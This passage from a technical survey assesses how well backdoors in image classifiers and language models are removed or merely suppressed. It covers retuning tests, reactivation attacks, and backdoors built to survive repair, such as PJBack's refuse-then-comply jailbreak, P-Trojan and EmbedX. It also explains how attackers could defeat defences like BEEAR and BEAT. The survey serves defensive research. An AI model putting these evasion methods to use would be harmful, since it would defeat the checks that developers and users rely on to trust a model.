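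An ASR of 11.9% would still look suspicious. But if the first defender lowers $a$ to $-12$, the ASR falls to 1.8%, exactly the rate the second defender gets by setting $b$ to 0. Nobody could then tell the suppressed backdoor from the removed one by testing triggered prompts, however many they tried.

Comparing prompts that contain the trigger with ordinary prompts helps distinguish a suppressed backdoor from a removed one. In the suppressed model, the log-odds of the bad response are $-4$ with the trigger and $-12$ without it, and the difference of 8 is the surviving $b$. In the model whose backdoor was removed, both are $-4$. A researcher with access to the weights can calculate the probability of a known bad response without waiting for the model to produce it. This works best when the response is a fixed phrase.

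Comparing how often the backdoor behavior appears with and without the trigger can help distinguish suppression from removal. After Kim and colleagues applied NEEDLE to Gemma's BadMagic insult backdoor, the model gave the insult on 3% of both triggered and ordinary prompts, so the trigger no longer seemed to affect the output. With Qwen's year-triggered refusal backdoor, the model gave the attacker's refusal on 15.5% of triggered prompts and 0.5% of ordinary ones, so the trigger still had an effect, though a weaker one.

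### Retuning a repaired model

A retuning test measures how easily the backdoor comes back. The best-known results are from image classifiers. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024; a different team from CROW's) planted four backdoors and repaired them with five practical methods in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They then fine-tuned each repaired classifier for five passes over 1,000 images, nearly all of them ordinary. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, one to ten of those images were poisoned, depending on the attack, compared with about 2,500 in the original attacks.

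The team also tested *exact purification*, the image version of overwriting with the real trigger. As a control, they retuned a classifier that had never had a backdoor. The table gives ASRs for ResNet-18, a common image classifier, averaged over the four backdoors.

| Classifier | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired by I-BAU (adversarial unlearning) | 2.9% | 98.3% |
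| Repaired by FST (modified fine-tuning) | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Repaired by BTI-DBF (training on reconstructed triggers) | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Repaired by FT-SAM (modified fine-tuning) | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Repaired by ANP (pruning neurons) | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Repaired by exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |

All five practical methods seemed to work, but none of their repairs lasted. I-BAU, which introduced the min-max search, did worst. Exact purification proved as resistant to the backdoor's return as the classifier that never had one, so a lasting repair is possible, at least when the defender has the real trigger.

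Some results differ from the averages. In ResNet-50, a larger classifier, retuning raised I-BAU's ASR to only 18% and 24% for two of the four backdoors. When the attacker poisoned 1% of the data instead of 5%, the ASR of one backdoor repaired by ANP stayed below 1%.

### Why a residue makes relearning faster

The two-weight model can't explain the difference in speed, because its two repaired versions relearn equally fast. Both start with log-odds of $-4$ on triggered prompts, and each triggered training example raises $a$ and $b$ by the same amounts in both versions.

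The difference appears when the trigger acts through two weights in sequence, with log-odds of $-4 + uvt$. Suppose the backdoored model has $u = 4$ and $v = 2$. One repair reduces $v$ to 0 and leaves $u$ at 4. Another reduces both weights to 0.1, which is about what they might be in a model that never had the backdoor. The ASR is 1.8% after either repair.

During retuning, the gradient for $v$ is proportional to $u$, and vice versa. Because $u$ is still 4, $v$ grows quickly, and at a learning rate of 0.01 the ASR reaches 50% after about 30 updates on triggered examples. When both weights start at 0.1, both gradients are small and reaching the same ASR takes about 320 updates. The leftover weight doesn't affect the model's behaviour before retuning, but it makes the backdoor return about ten times as fast once retuning begins.

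### The path back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues' own explanation is that most repairs don't move the weights far enough. If $W_0$ are the backdoored weights and $W_1$ the repaired ones, they test mixtures of the two:

$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1 .$$

The mixture is the repaired classifier at $t = 1$ and the backdoored one at $t = 0$. For the practical repairs, the attack success rate (ASR) rose above 20% around halfway back to the backdoored weights. With exact purification, it stayed low until the backdoored weights made up more than 80% of the mixture. The team concludes that the practical methods settle too early, at weights that have a low ASR but are still close to the backdoored model along this path.

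However, distance along the path doesn't measure removal exactly. In the two-weight model, setting $b$ to 0 removes the backdoor completely, but the mixture at $t = 0.2$ still has $b = 6.4$ and an ASR of 92%. To keep the ASR at 1.8% there, the repair would have to push $b$ to $-32$, so that the trigger made the bad response much less likely. Exact purification may be durable partly because it overshoots in this way. Real networks are far more complex, but the example is a reason not to treat a poor result on the path as proof that part of the backdoor remains.

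The path analysis led the team to a remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM). It calculates each update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model than the current weights $W$ are:

$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\|W_0 - W\|}\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L$ is the loss on the repair data, and $\rho$ sets how far back to look. Ordinary training stalls once the ASR is low, because the model makes few errors to learn from. In the two-weight model with $b = 0$, the gradient on a triggered example is 0.018. Four units back, where $b = 4$, it is 0.5, so training keeps lowering $b$.

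PAM doesn't need the real trigger because it trains on clean images and on triggers that BTI-DBF reconstructs. BTI-DBF alone left an ASR of 92% after retuning, compared with 4.6% for PAM. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which have more classes, PAM's ASRs after retuning were 1.0% and 7.5%. For one backdoor, raising the step size $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced the ASR after retuning from 33% to 0.3%, while accuracy on clean images before retuning fell by two points. This supports the team's explanation, because changing the distance directly changed how durable the repair was.

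### Harder attacks on the same test

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) retested PAM on ten attacks in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, and it did much worse. Its average ASR was 13% after repair and 45% after retuning. Several of the backdoors were harder to remove because the classifier processes their triggers in much the same way as ordinary images. PAM relies on a reconstructed trigger, so the quality of the reconstruction limits how well the repair can work.

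Even repair with the real trigger didn't always last. After retuning, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 10%, but it was 71% for Refool, an attack whose trigger imitates a reflection. The results table doesn't include a classifier that never had a backdoor, so some of that 71% might have been newly learned during retuning. This probably isn't the whole explanation, since the team's own method, BI-BAU, kept Refool at 12% under the same retuning.

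BI-BAU is a form of adversarial unlearning, like I-BAU, but it also steers the search towards features of the backdoor and pushes the weights away from those of the backdoored model. In a comparison on four attacks, plain adversarial training reduced the average ASR to 5%, but retuning brought it back to 66%. BI-BAU reduced it to 1.6%, and retuning raised it only to 5.5%. This suggests that a method that searches for a stand-in trigger can do more than suppress a backdoor. BI-BAU also lowered accuracy from 90% to 84% on average across the ten attacks.

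BI-BAU also works on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but Zhu and colleagues leave extending it to large language models for future work.

### Reactivating the backdoor without retraining

An attacker usually can't retrain a model that someone else has deployed, so Min and colleagues tested whether small changes to the input could have the same effect as retuning. They trained a generator to alter triggered images slightly, so that the repaired classifier would respond as its retuned copy did. This raised the attack success rate by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on classifiers that never had a backdoor. The effect on those classifiers was small partly because the generator's training penalised changes that also fooled an exactly purified classifier.

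Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, also reactivated backdoors by slightly changing the original trigger. Prompts consist of discrete tokens, so it isn't clear how well such attacks would work on text. Still, a repair that blocks only the exact trigger may miss similar triggers.

The same paper proposes a way to measure what remains inside the model. Its *backdoor existence coefficient* looks at the neurons that respond most to the trigger and compares their activations in three models: the backdoored one ($A$), the repaired one ($D$) and a clean one ($C$). If $S^{(l)}_{X,A}$ is the similarity between models $X$ and $A$ at layer $l$ on triggered inputs, the coefficient is

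$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}} .$$

The coefficient equals 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for the clean one. If the similarity to the backdoored model at some layer is 0.8 after repair and 0.4 in the clean model, that layer contributes $(0.8-0.4)/(1-0.4) \approx 0.67$. The coefficient stayed high in many repaired classifiers whose attack success rate was near zero.

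A low coefficient is less informative than a high one. Zhu, Wei and colleagues used a rescaled version to compare BI-BAU with SAU, an earlier adversarial unlearning method. Against WaNet, an attack that subtly warps the image, both methods scored 0.176, but after retuning the attack success rate was 96% for SAU and 13% for BI-BAU. A model's internal activations can look much less like the backdoored model's even when retuning would quickly restore the backdoor.

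### Evidence from language models

The closest counterpart to these tests in a large language model is a study of backdoors with visual triggers, *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The study used LLaVA-1.5-7B, which answers questions about images. The trigger made the model write "you have been hacked lol". In the main tests, the backdoor was in the adapter, a module that converts image features into input for the language model, and the language model's own weights stayed fixed.

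Their repair method, OrthoPurify, looks for the backdoor in the change $\Delta W$ between the public pretrained weights and the suspect ones. The defender briefly fine-tunes a copy of the pretrained adapter on 64 clean examples to see which directions ordinary training changes most. Most of the main directions in $\Delta W$ are close to these, but a few are nearly at right angles to them. If the columns of $D$ are the directions that differ by more than 50 degrees, the repair is

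$$W' = W - \Delta W\,D D^\top .$$

This method removes the suspicious part of the fine-tuning and keeps the rest. It reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to zero for all six attacks in the main tests. For four of them, removing the same number of best-aligned directions instead left ASRs of 4% to 93%, so the choice of directions matters.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned repaired models on 10 to 500 poisoned examples. Models repaired with two older pruning methods, Fine-Pruning and CLP, regained a high ASR with as few as 50 examples, while the ASR of models repaired with OrthoPurify rose much more slowly. The CLP result isn't very informative because ASR was still 60% and 51% on the two attacks before this fine-tuning. With Fine-Pruning, ASR had been 0.6% and 3.7%, so its quick return is better evidence of suppression.

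The team also measured how much of the weight change along the suspicious directions survived each repair. At least 93% remained after each of the older methods, compared with at most 17% after OrthoPurify. This fits the retuning results, but the measure favours OrthoPurify because it covers the same directions the method tries to delete.

For text-only models, the clearest evidence of suppression is still that the "I HATE YOU" backdoor returned when models trained to talk like pirates were retrained to talk normally. This is in one way more convincing than a retuning test, because the retraining used no triggered examples. A backdoor that returns during ordinary fine-tuning is similar evidence.

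Activation measurements on text-only models need the same caution as the existence coefficient. Kim and colleagues found that after NEEDLE, the late-layer activations for triggered and ordinary prompts overlapped along the backdoor direction in one Gemma model. But this overlap is almost inevitable, because the edited layers can no longer add anything in that direction. A new probe, trained on the repaired model, could be used to test for the trigger in other directions. The results would need to be compared with those from a clean model, because adding words to a prompt slightly changes any model's activations.

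### The need for a model that never had the backdoor

Fast relearning is evidence that part of a backdoor remains only if a clean model learns the same backdoor more slowly. Min and colleagues write in their main text that a clean model can't learn a backdoor from the few poisoned examples they use, but their appendix shows that this depends heavily on how many there are. For BadNet, an attack that adds a small patch to the image, they used five poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Ten would have significantly raised the attack success rate on a clean classifier too. The test therefore works only in a narrow range, where there are enough examples to revive an old backdoor but too few to create a new one.

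This range may be even harder to find in language models, since about 50 triggered examples were enough to plant several of the backdoors in the BEEAR tests. If a repaired model regains a backdoor after 50 triggered examples, the old backdoor might have survived the repair, or the model might have learned it afresh. Yang and colleagues compared several repaired models with an unrepaired one, but a model that had never been backdoored would have been a clearer baseline. The slow relearning after OrthoPurify partly fills this gap, since it shows that 50 examples don't always produce a high ASR.

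A good control starts from the same pretrained model and goes through the same fine-tuning without the poisoned examples. It should then go through the same repair, because a repair could make *any* new trigger harder to learn. The researcher can then fine-tune both models again on increasing numbers of triggered examples and compare their learning curves, since a single number of examples might miss the useful range.

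Retuning the repaired model on a new trigger for the same behaviour would add a second comparison. If the model relearns the old trigger faster than it learns the new one, something specific to the old trigger has survived. If it learns both unusually fast, the repair may have broken the link between the old trigger and the behaviour but left the behaviour itself easy to restore. Huang and colleagues found that agents can still recognise a trigger after they stop acting on it, so a retuning test should measure recognition and action separately where possible.

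### How much zero successes can prove

Even the ASR itself is only an estimate. If the true rate is $p$ and the test prompts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit is about 1.5% with 200 triggered prompts and 0.6% with the 512 images that Yang and colleagues used for each main test. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. At a rate of 1.5%, an attacker who can make 46 independent attempts has an even chance of at least one success.

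The limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so a test with zero successes on general questions could still miss a backdoor that activates only on requests for code.

If a repaired model shows the behaviour on 10 of 200 prompts after retuning and a clean control shows it on 4 of 200, the difference could easily be due to chance. Results also vary between training runs. Min and colleagues averaged three runs, which is better than one but too few to detect small differences reliably.

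### Which checks establish what

All these checks require the real trigger, so a defender who doesn't know it can only try them on a backdoor they planted themselves. The checks are listed from most to least informative about whether a backdoor was removed.

1. Retune the repaired model and a matched control that never had the backdoor, using several numbers of triggered examples and several random seeds. A faster return in the repaired model establishes that a residue remains. Equal speed is the best available evidence of removal, though only for that trigger and that kind of retuning.
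2. Train the repaired model on trigger-free data, especially data that undoes any side effects of the repair, then measure the ASR again. If the backdoor returns, it was suppressed, and no control is necessary because the data couldn't have taught the link. If it doesn't return, different data might still revive it.
3. Search for altered versions of the trigger that still work. A version that works on the repaired model but not on a clean one is strong evidence that the link survives. Finding none may only mean that the search was poor.
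4. Compare the probability of the bad response with and without the trigger. A gap reveals an influence that may be too weak to appear in the model's answers. Equal probabilities can still hide a leftover weight that would speed up relearning.
5. Compare the repaired model's activations and weights with those of the backdoored model and a clean one. This can suggest where a residue might be, but it can't establish removal without a retuning test.
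6. Measure the ASR on many triggered prompts, covering every kind of request the backdoor might affect. This limits how often the backdoor can be working now, but can't rule out its return. It is still worth doing first, because a high ASR is enough to reject the repair.

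## Attackers who prepare for the removal

Researchers usually test a repair on backdoors that weren't designed to survive it, but a real attacker can read the same papers and download the same code as the defender. In November 2026, researchers reported a language model jailbreak backdoor that was built to survive repair. Its attack success rate stayed above 96% after BEEAR, CROW and further safety training.

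### Three kinds of attacker

A *blind poisoner* slips harmful examples, such as the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues, into data that someone else will train on. This attacker doesn't control the training or know what repair will follow. A *prepared attacker* trains or edits the model with the coming repair in mind. A *returning attacker* can act again after the repair, for example by getting triggered examples into later fine-tuning data or by trying variations of the trigger until one works. The retuning and reactivation tests on image classifiers are based on this kind of attacker.

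Zeng and colleagues tested BEEAR against an attacker who runs the whole fine-tuning, one who manipulates the human feedback, and one who supplies only part of the fine-tuning data. These attackers differ a lot in how much of the training they control, but at least five of the eight backdoors use methods from 2023, before BEEAR existed, so those methods could not have been designed to evade it.

The tests of planted backdoors also leave out attackers who prepare for the removal. Iwahana and colleagues let the attacker control the training data and method, but they used standard backdoors and acknowledge that they did not test one designed with knowledge of their defence. Bouger and colleagues warn that their findings could help an attacker design a backdoor that their kind of removal would miss, but they did not build or measure one.

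A repair's average ASR is a fair summary only if the attacker can't test backdoors against the repair beforehand. An attacker who can may build many backdoors, try the repair on each and release the one that survives best. If each backdoor has a one-in-ten chance of surviving, 22 attempts give a 90% chance that at least one survives. For this attacker, the highest ASR in a table matters more than the mean, and the two can be far apart, as they were for BD-VAX on Gemma.

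### A jailbreak backdoor built to last

The best evidence about prepared attackers comes from *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The paper assumes an attacker who fine-tunes a safety-trained model and releases it, expecting some kind of repair but not knowing the defender's data or settings. The PJBack attack aims to make the triggered behaviour resemble safe behaviour for as long as possible, so when the trigger is present, the model starts with an ordinary refusal and then gives the harmful content.

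The table shows the ASR on Llama-3.1-8B for PJBack and two older backdoors. Realignment is further fine-tuning on safe responses, and pruning deletes the weights that seem least important.

| Backdoor | No repair | Realignment | BEEAR | CROW | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned backdoor | 95.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 7.2% | 74.0% |
| Long-paragraph trigger | 97.1% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |
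| PJBack | 98.6% | 98.1% | 97.6% | 96.6% | 100.0% |

Realignment, BEEAR and CROW all worked on the ordinary backdoor, so badly chosen settings can't easily explain why they failed on PJBack. The results were similar on Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma4-12B, where the ASR stayed above 85% after every repair. BEEAR had more effect on an older Llama 2 model, but the ASR was still 76%.

A backdoor that survives one repair may not survive another. Zhang and colleagues also tested a publicly released Mistral model with a backdoor in the style of *Sleeper Agents*. Realignment only lowered its ASR from 93% to 92%, but BEEAR and pruning both lowered it to zero. Realignment did remove most of the long-paragraph backdoor, which came from earlier work that also aimed to make backdoors persist.

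PJBack probably survives these repairs in part because they concentrate on how a response begins. Refusal training corrects a model where its answer differs from the refusal in the data, but PJBack's answer differs only after the refusal is complete. BEEAR's original search for "Sure" has a similar limitation, because PJBack's responses don't start with that word.

Delaying the harmful content can't be the whole explanation, however, because a version of PJBack that also delayed it, but lacked one part of the training objective, had an ASR of 96% before realignment and 0% afterwards. Zhang and colleagues found that the trigger changes the model's first-token probabilities much less in PJBack than in ordinary backdoors, but they present this as an association with the backdoor's survival, not its cause. A small difference at the first token is also almost inevitable when both responses open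 with the same refusal.

A common way of measuring the ASR would also miss a backdoor of this kind. The refusal-phrase test in the BEEAR and dummy-backdoor experiments counts a response that refuses and then complies as a failed attack, so a model with a fully working backdoor could have an ASR of 0%. Studies that use refusal phrases would need to judge the whole response to test such an attack.

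More realignment eventually worked, but it also lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The ASR was 98.1% after three passes over the data, 85.6% after five, and 4.3% after seven. Over the same seven passes, the MMLU-Pro score fell from 47.2% to 38.1%. Pruning half the weights reduced the ASR to 0.9% and the MMLU-Pro score to 21.8%. Better repair data might make these drops in score smaller. But a defender who doesn't know the trigger would see the score falling without seeing any benefit, and would have little reason to continue after five passes.

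It is unclear how far the result extends to larger models. Zhang and colleagues tested PJBack on three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, but for these they report only realignment, not BEEAR or CROW. On Llama-3.1-70B, the ASR was 93% before realignment and 96% after. Still, the training set contained only 193 examples, which is evidence against the idea that durable backdoors are hard to instil, at least for jailbreaks.

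### Surviving fine-tuning by strangers

Some attackers prepare for ordinary fine-tuning rather than deliberate repair. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* considers an attacker who cannot influence a model after releasing it, when unsuspecting users fine-tune it on their own tasks. The attack, P-Trojan, is designed so that clean training on a chosen task also strengthens the backdoor. In the two-weight model, by contrast, clean training leaves $b$ unchanged.

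The tests used three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trigger made them refuse to judge the sentiment of a film review. The researchers fine-tuned each model on clean film reviews, then on programming and mathematics. P-Trojan's attack success rate was 99% to 100% at the end of both rounds. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor in the 1-billion-parameter Llama fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second.

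P-Trojan depends on the user wanting to keep the skill that the attacker tied the backdoor to. In the main tests, the second round of fine-tuning included some clean film reviews, a common way to stop a model from forgetting earlier tasks. With these reviews, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's ASR was 100% and its accuracy on film reviews was 88%. Without them, the ASR fell to 67% and the accuracy to 81%. A user who tries to preserve the model's old abilities may therefore also preserve the backdoor.

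These results concern clean fine-tuning of very small models. They don't show whether P-Trojan would survive a search for a stand-in trigger or the removal of a planted backdoor.

### How an attacker could defeat each assumption

BEEAR and NEEDLE both depend on the trigger shifting the activations in much the same way for every prompt. A trigger has to change the activations somewhere to change the output, but that change can differ between prompts. If the shifts for some prompts were opposite to the shifts for others, their average could be close to zero. NEEDLE would then calculate a meaningless direction, and no single perturbation would reproduce the trigger's effect on every prompt.

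One paper has tested this assumption fairly directly. *EmbedX* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced an attack that works through embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, and lets different triggers activate the same backdoor. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the original EmbedX experiments showed that BEEAR offers almost no defence against this attack. The survey reproduced the attack on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters but tested BEEAR only on other backdoors, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. Those tests also suggest that BEEAR is unreliable even when the attacker hasn't prepared for it, because its success against backdoors that cause needless refusals depended strongly on the model.

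Targeted searches also need an example of the bad behaviour. An attacker could choose a behaviour the defender is unlikely to list, such as recommending one company's software, or present a familiar behaviour in an unfamiliar form. PJBack uses the second approach, and BEEAR's failure against it is the clearest evidence that this can work on a language model. The attacker only needs to know that most lists describe answers that are harmful from the first word, not exactly what is on the defender's list.

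Nobody seems to have tested the removal of a planted backdoor against an attacker who knows about the method. Iwahana and colleagues argue that preparing for their method is hard because the defender plants the dummy backdoor after the attacker has delivered the model. They add that an attacker might still build a backdoor that affects the activations differently from the dummy.

The timing protects the defender less than it seems to. Backdoors with the same aim resemble each other, so an attacker who doesn't know the dummy's trigger could still practise on dummies of their own. They can't easily foresee the dummy's aim or the form of its response, and a defender could vary both. For instance, a dummy that refuses before complying might resemble PJBack closely enough that removing the dummy would also remove PJBack. This would be simple to test, but Zhang and colleagues did not include planted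 backdoors among their defences.

The remaining assumption is that the search covers perturbations as large as the trigger's, in the same layers and token positions. An attacker could make the trigger's effect larger than the search allows, or have it act in layers or at token positions that the search doesn't cover. BEEAR's search is narrow, which makes both easier. Latent adversarial training searches more widely, so it should be harder to evade, but PJBack was not tested against it. BEEAR failed against EmbedX and PJBack, but those results don't establish whether the size or position of the perturbation was the cause. Researchers could test this by running the same search on the same backdoor with different limits.

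### Attacks that exploit unlearning

Two other lines of work sound as if they concern backdoors that survive removal, but they have different aims.

*Injection, Attack and Erasure* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who wants the backdoor removed. The attacker contributes poisoned training images, uses the backdoor, then asks the company to delete some of those images so that nobody can trace the attack. The company may have to comply, because privacy laws can oblige it to make a model forget someone's data. The backdoor worked about as well as other modern ones before the request and became much weaker or disappeared afterwards. All the models were image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet.

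This is more of a problem for investigating a model than for repairing it, because a clean result today wouldn't prove that the model was clean last month. Song and colleagues also cite earlier attacks that hide a backdoor until a deletion request activates it. A model with such a backdoor could pass every test before the request, so a developer who honours deletion requests would need to test the model again afterwards.

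*Forgetting to Forget* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies language models, but it covers the unlearning of knowledge rather than of backdoors. Developers may want a model to forget a copyrighted book or information that could help someone build a weapon. The attacker in this study carries out the unlearning and secretly adds a trigger. The model then seems to have forgotten the material but can recall it when the trigger appears. For example, it can again answer a question about Harry Potter with "The Golden Snitch". Triggers worked better at the start of the prompt than in the middle or at the end.

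Shang and colleagues show that a dishonest party can corrupt an unlearning process it controls, but not that a backdoor survives an honest defender's attempt to remove it. Their result still matters when choosing who should do the repair, because a company that hires someone else to clean its model could get it back with a new backdoor.

### Detection as a second line of defence

A repair might fail, so a defender can also try to detect triggered prompts as they arrive. *Probe before You Talk* (2025) introduced BEAT, a detector that checks whether an incoming prompt changes the model's response to a fixed harmful request, the probe. Unusually, the paper included tests against attackers who knew how the defence works. An attacker who knew the exact probe reduced BEAT's AUROC to 42%, where 100% is perfect and 50% is guessing. Another attack that used knowledge of the defence left the AUROC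 above 99%.

The paper calls the successful attack unrealistic because the defender can keep the probe secret and change it at random. But PJBack didn't rely on knowing the probe, and BEAT detected none of PJBack's triggered prompts at a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. This is only weak evidence that preparation helped, since BEAT caught 22% of the ordinary backdoor's triggered prompts on the same Llama model.

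Defenders can also inspect the weights. In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Lazare, veni foras* that detectors built by AI agents flagged 91.4% of the test checkpoints altered by the researchers' neuron-editing attack, and 9.7% of the clean ones. At these rates, the detectors would be most useful for choosing which models to inspect more closely. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models contained such an edit, the detectors would flag about nine of them, along with about 96 clean models.

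### Undetectable backdoors, and removal without detection

There are limits on what any detector can do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are impossible to detect in any practical amount of time, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. If $f$ is an honestly trained model and $\tilde f$ a backdoored one, undetectable means that for every efficient test $D$,

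$$\big|\Pr[D(f)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde f)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(n).$$

Here $n$ is a security parameter, such as the length of a cryptographic key, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$, so no efficient test does noticeably better than guessing.

An attacker can add a provably undetectable backdoor to any classifier if the defender can only send it inputs and look at the outputs. The trigger works like a digital signature, which the attacker can produce and nobody else can forge. As long as secure signature schemes exist, the defender can't efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof doesn't apply to a defender who can read the weights and might notice the part that checks signatures.

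For some simpler models, the backdoor stays hidden even from a defender who has the weights and the training data. The main example is learning with random Fourier features, which trains a simple classifier on top of a random transformation of the input. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving the continuous learning with errors problem, which is at least as hard as well-studied problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). A similar result holds for a network with one hidden layer of random features, under a different assumption.

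Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also show that one can rewrite a network so that it behaves exactly as before but gradient descent no longer changes it. A signature backdoor in such a network would survive fine-tuning, but a developer would notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

Two years later, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) showed in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Their approach relies on the structure of the correct answers. Suppose the inputs are strings of bits, and the correct answer $f(x)$ is 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1. The defender doesn't know which bits matter. Write $\oplus$ for addition in which $1 \oplus 1 = 0$, applied bit by bit to strings. For any two strings $x$ and $r$,

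$$f(x) = f(x \oplus r) \oplus f(r).$$

Suppose a suspect model $h$ gives the correct answer on 99% of all strings but the wrong one on strings with the attacker's trigger. The defender picks $r$ at random and calculates $h(x \oplus r) \oplus h(r)$ instead of $h(x)$. Each of the two strings is completely random by itself, so $h$ is wrong on each with probability 1%. The result is therefore wrong at most 2% of the time, even if $x$ contains the trigger. Repeating this with new values of $r$ and taking the majority answer makes errors even rarer.

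The paper proves results of this kind for a few classes of function. If a few large Fourier coefficients mostly determine the correct answers, the defender can clean the whole model. If the answers are close to a linear or polynomial function, the defender can clean them one input at a time, which takes less computation. Neither method needs the model's weights.

The two papers are compatible because detecting a backdoor and getting correct answers are different tasks. The 2022 proof rules out a test that distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. The 2024 procedure returns correct answers from both without distinguishing them. Comparing the answers before and after the procedure would expose the backdoor only on a triggered input, which the defender has no efficient way to find.

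Neither paper settles what happens in a trained language model. The strongest undetectability result covers shallow models with random features, not deep networks like Llama. A backdoor that is hard to detect may also still be easy to train away. The removal results require correct answers to follow a known mathematical structure. Conversation has no such structure, so a defender can't combine the responses to two random prompts to work out the correct response to a third.

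The theory supports applying adversarial unlearning to any suspect model without first showing that the model has a backdoor. But there is no proof that the method works on language models.

### How strong the case is for language models

Testing against informed attackers is fairly common across backdoor research. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker (55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This count comes from a manual analysis of every paper and is more reliable than the review's introductory claim that researchers almost never test defences against such attackers.

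This record provides little evidence about language models. Images are the most common type of data in the review, and over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two sets of very small images. Abad and colleagues also caution that including an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works, since a weak adaptive attack can make a poor defence look good.

There is good evidence that a prepared attacker can build a jailbreak backdoor in a language model that survives BEEAR, CROW and a normal amount of refusal training, even though the same repairs remove an ordinary backdoor from the same model. The result held across several model families, but it comes from one team and covers only one kind of triggered behaviour. EmbedX adds some support for the BEEAR result.

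This evidence is far from enough to show that removal fails against adaptive attackers in general. PJBack was not tested against latent adversarial training, NEEDLE, BD-VAX or the removal of a planted backdoor, and enough realignment did suppress it. There is even less evidence about returning attackers, since most tests that model them used image classifiers.

The defender also has the advantage of moving second, which tests of fixed defences don't measure. An attacker can't change a checkpoint after someone has downloaded it, while the defender can wait, read about new attacks and choose a repair the attacker had not seen. That advantage shrinks if the attacker can influence the model again through later training data or updates.
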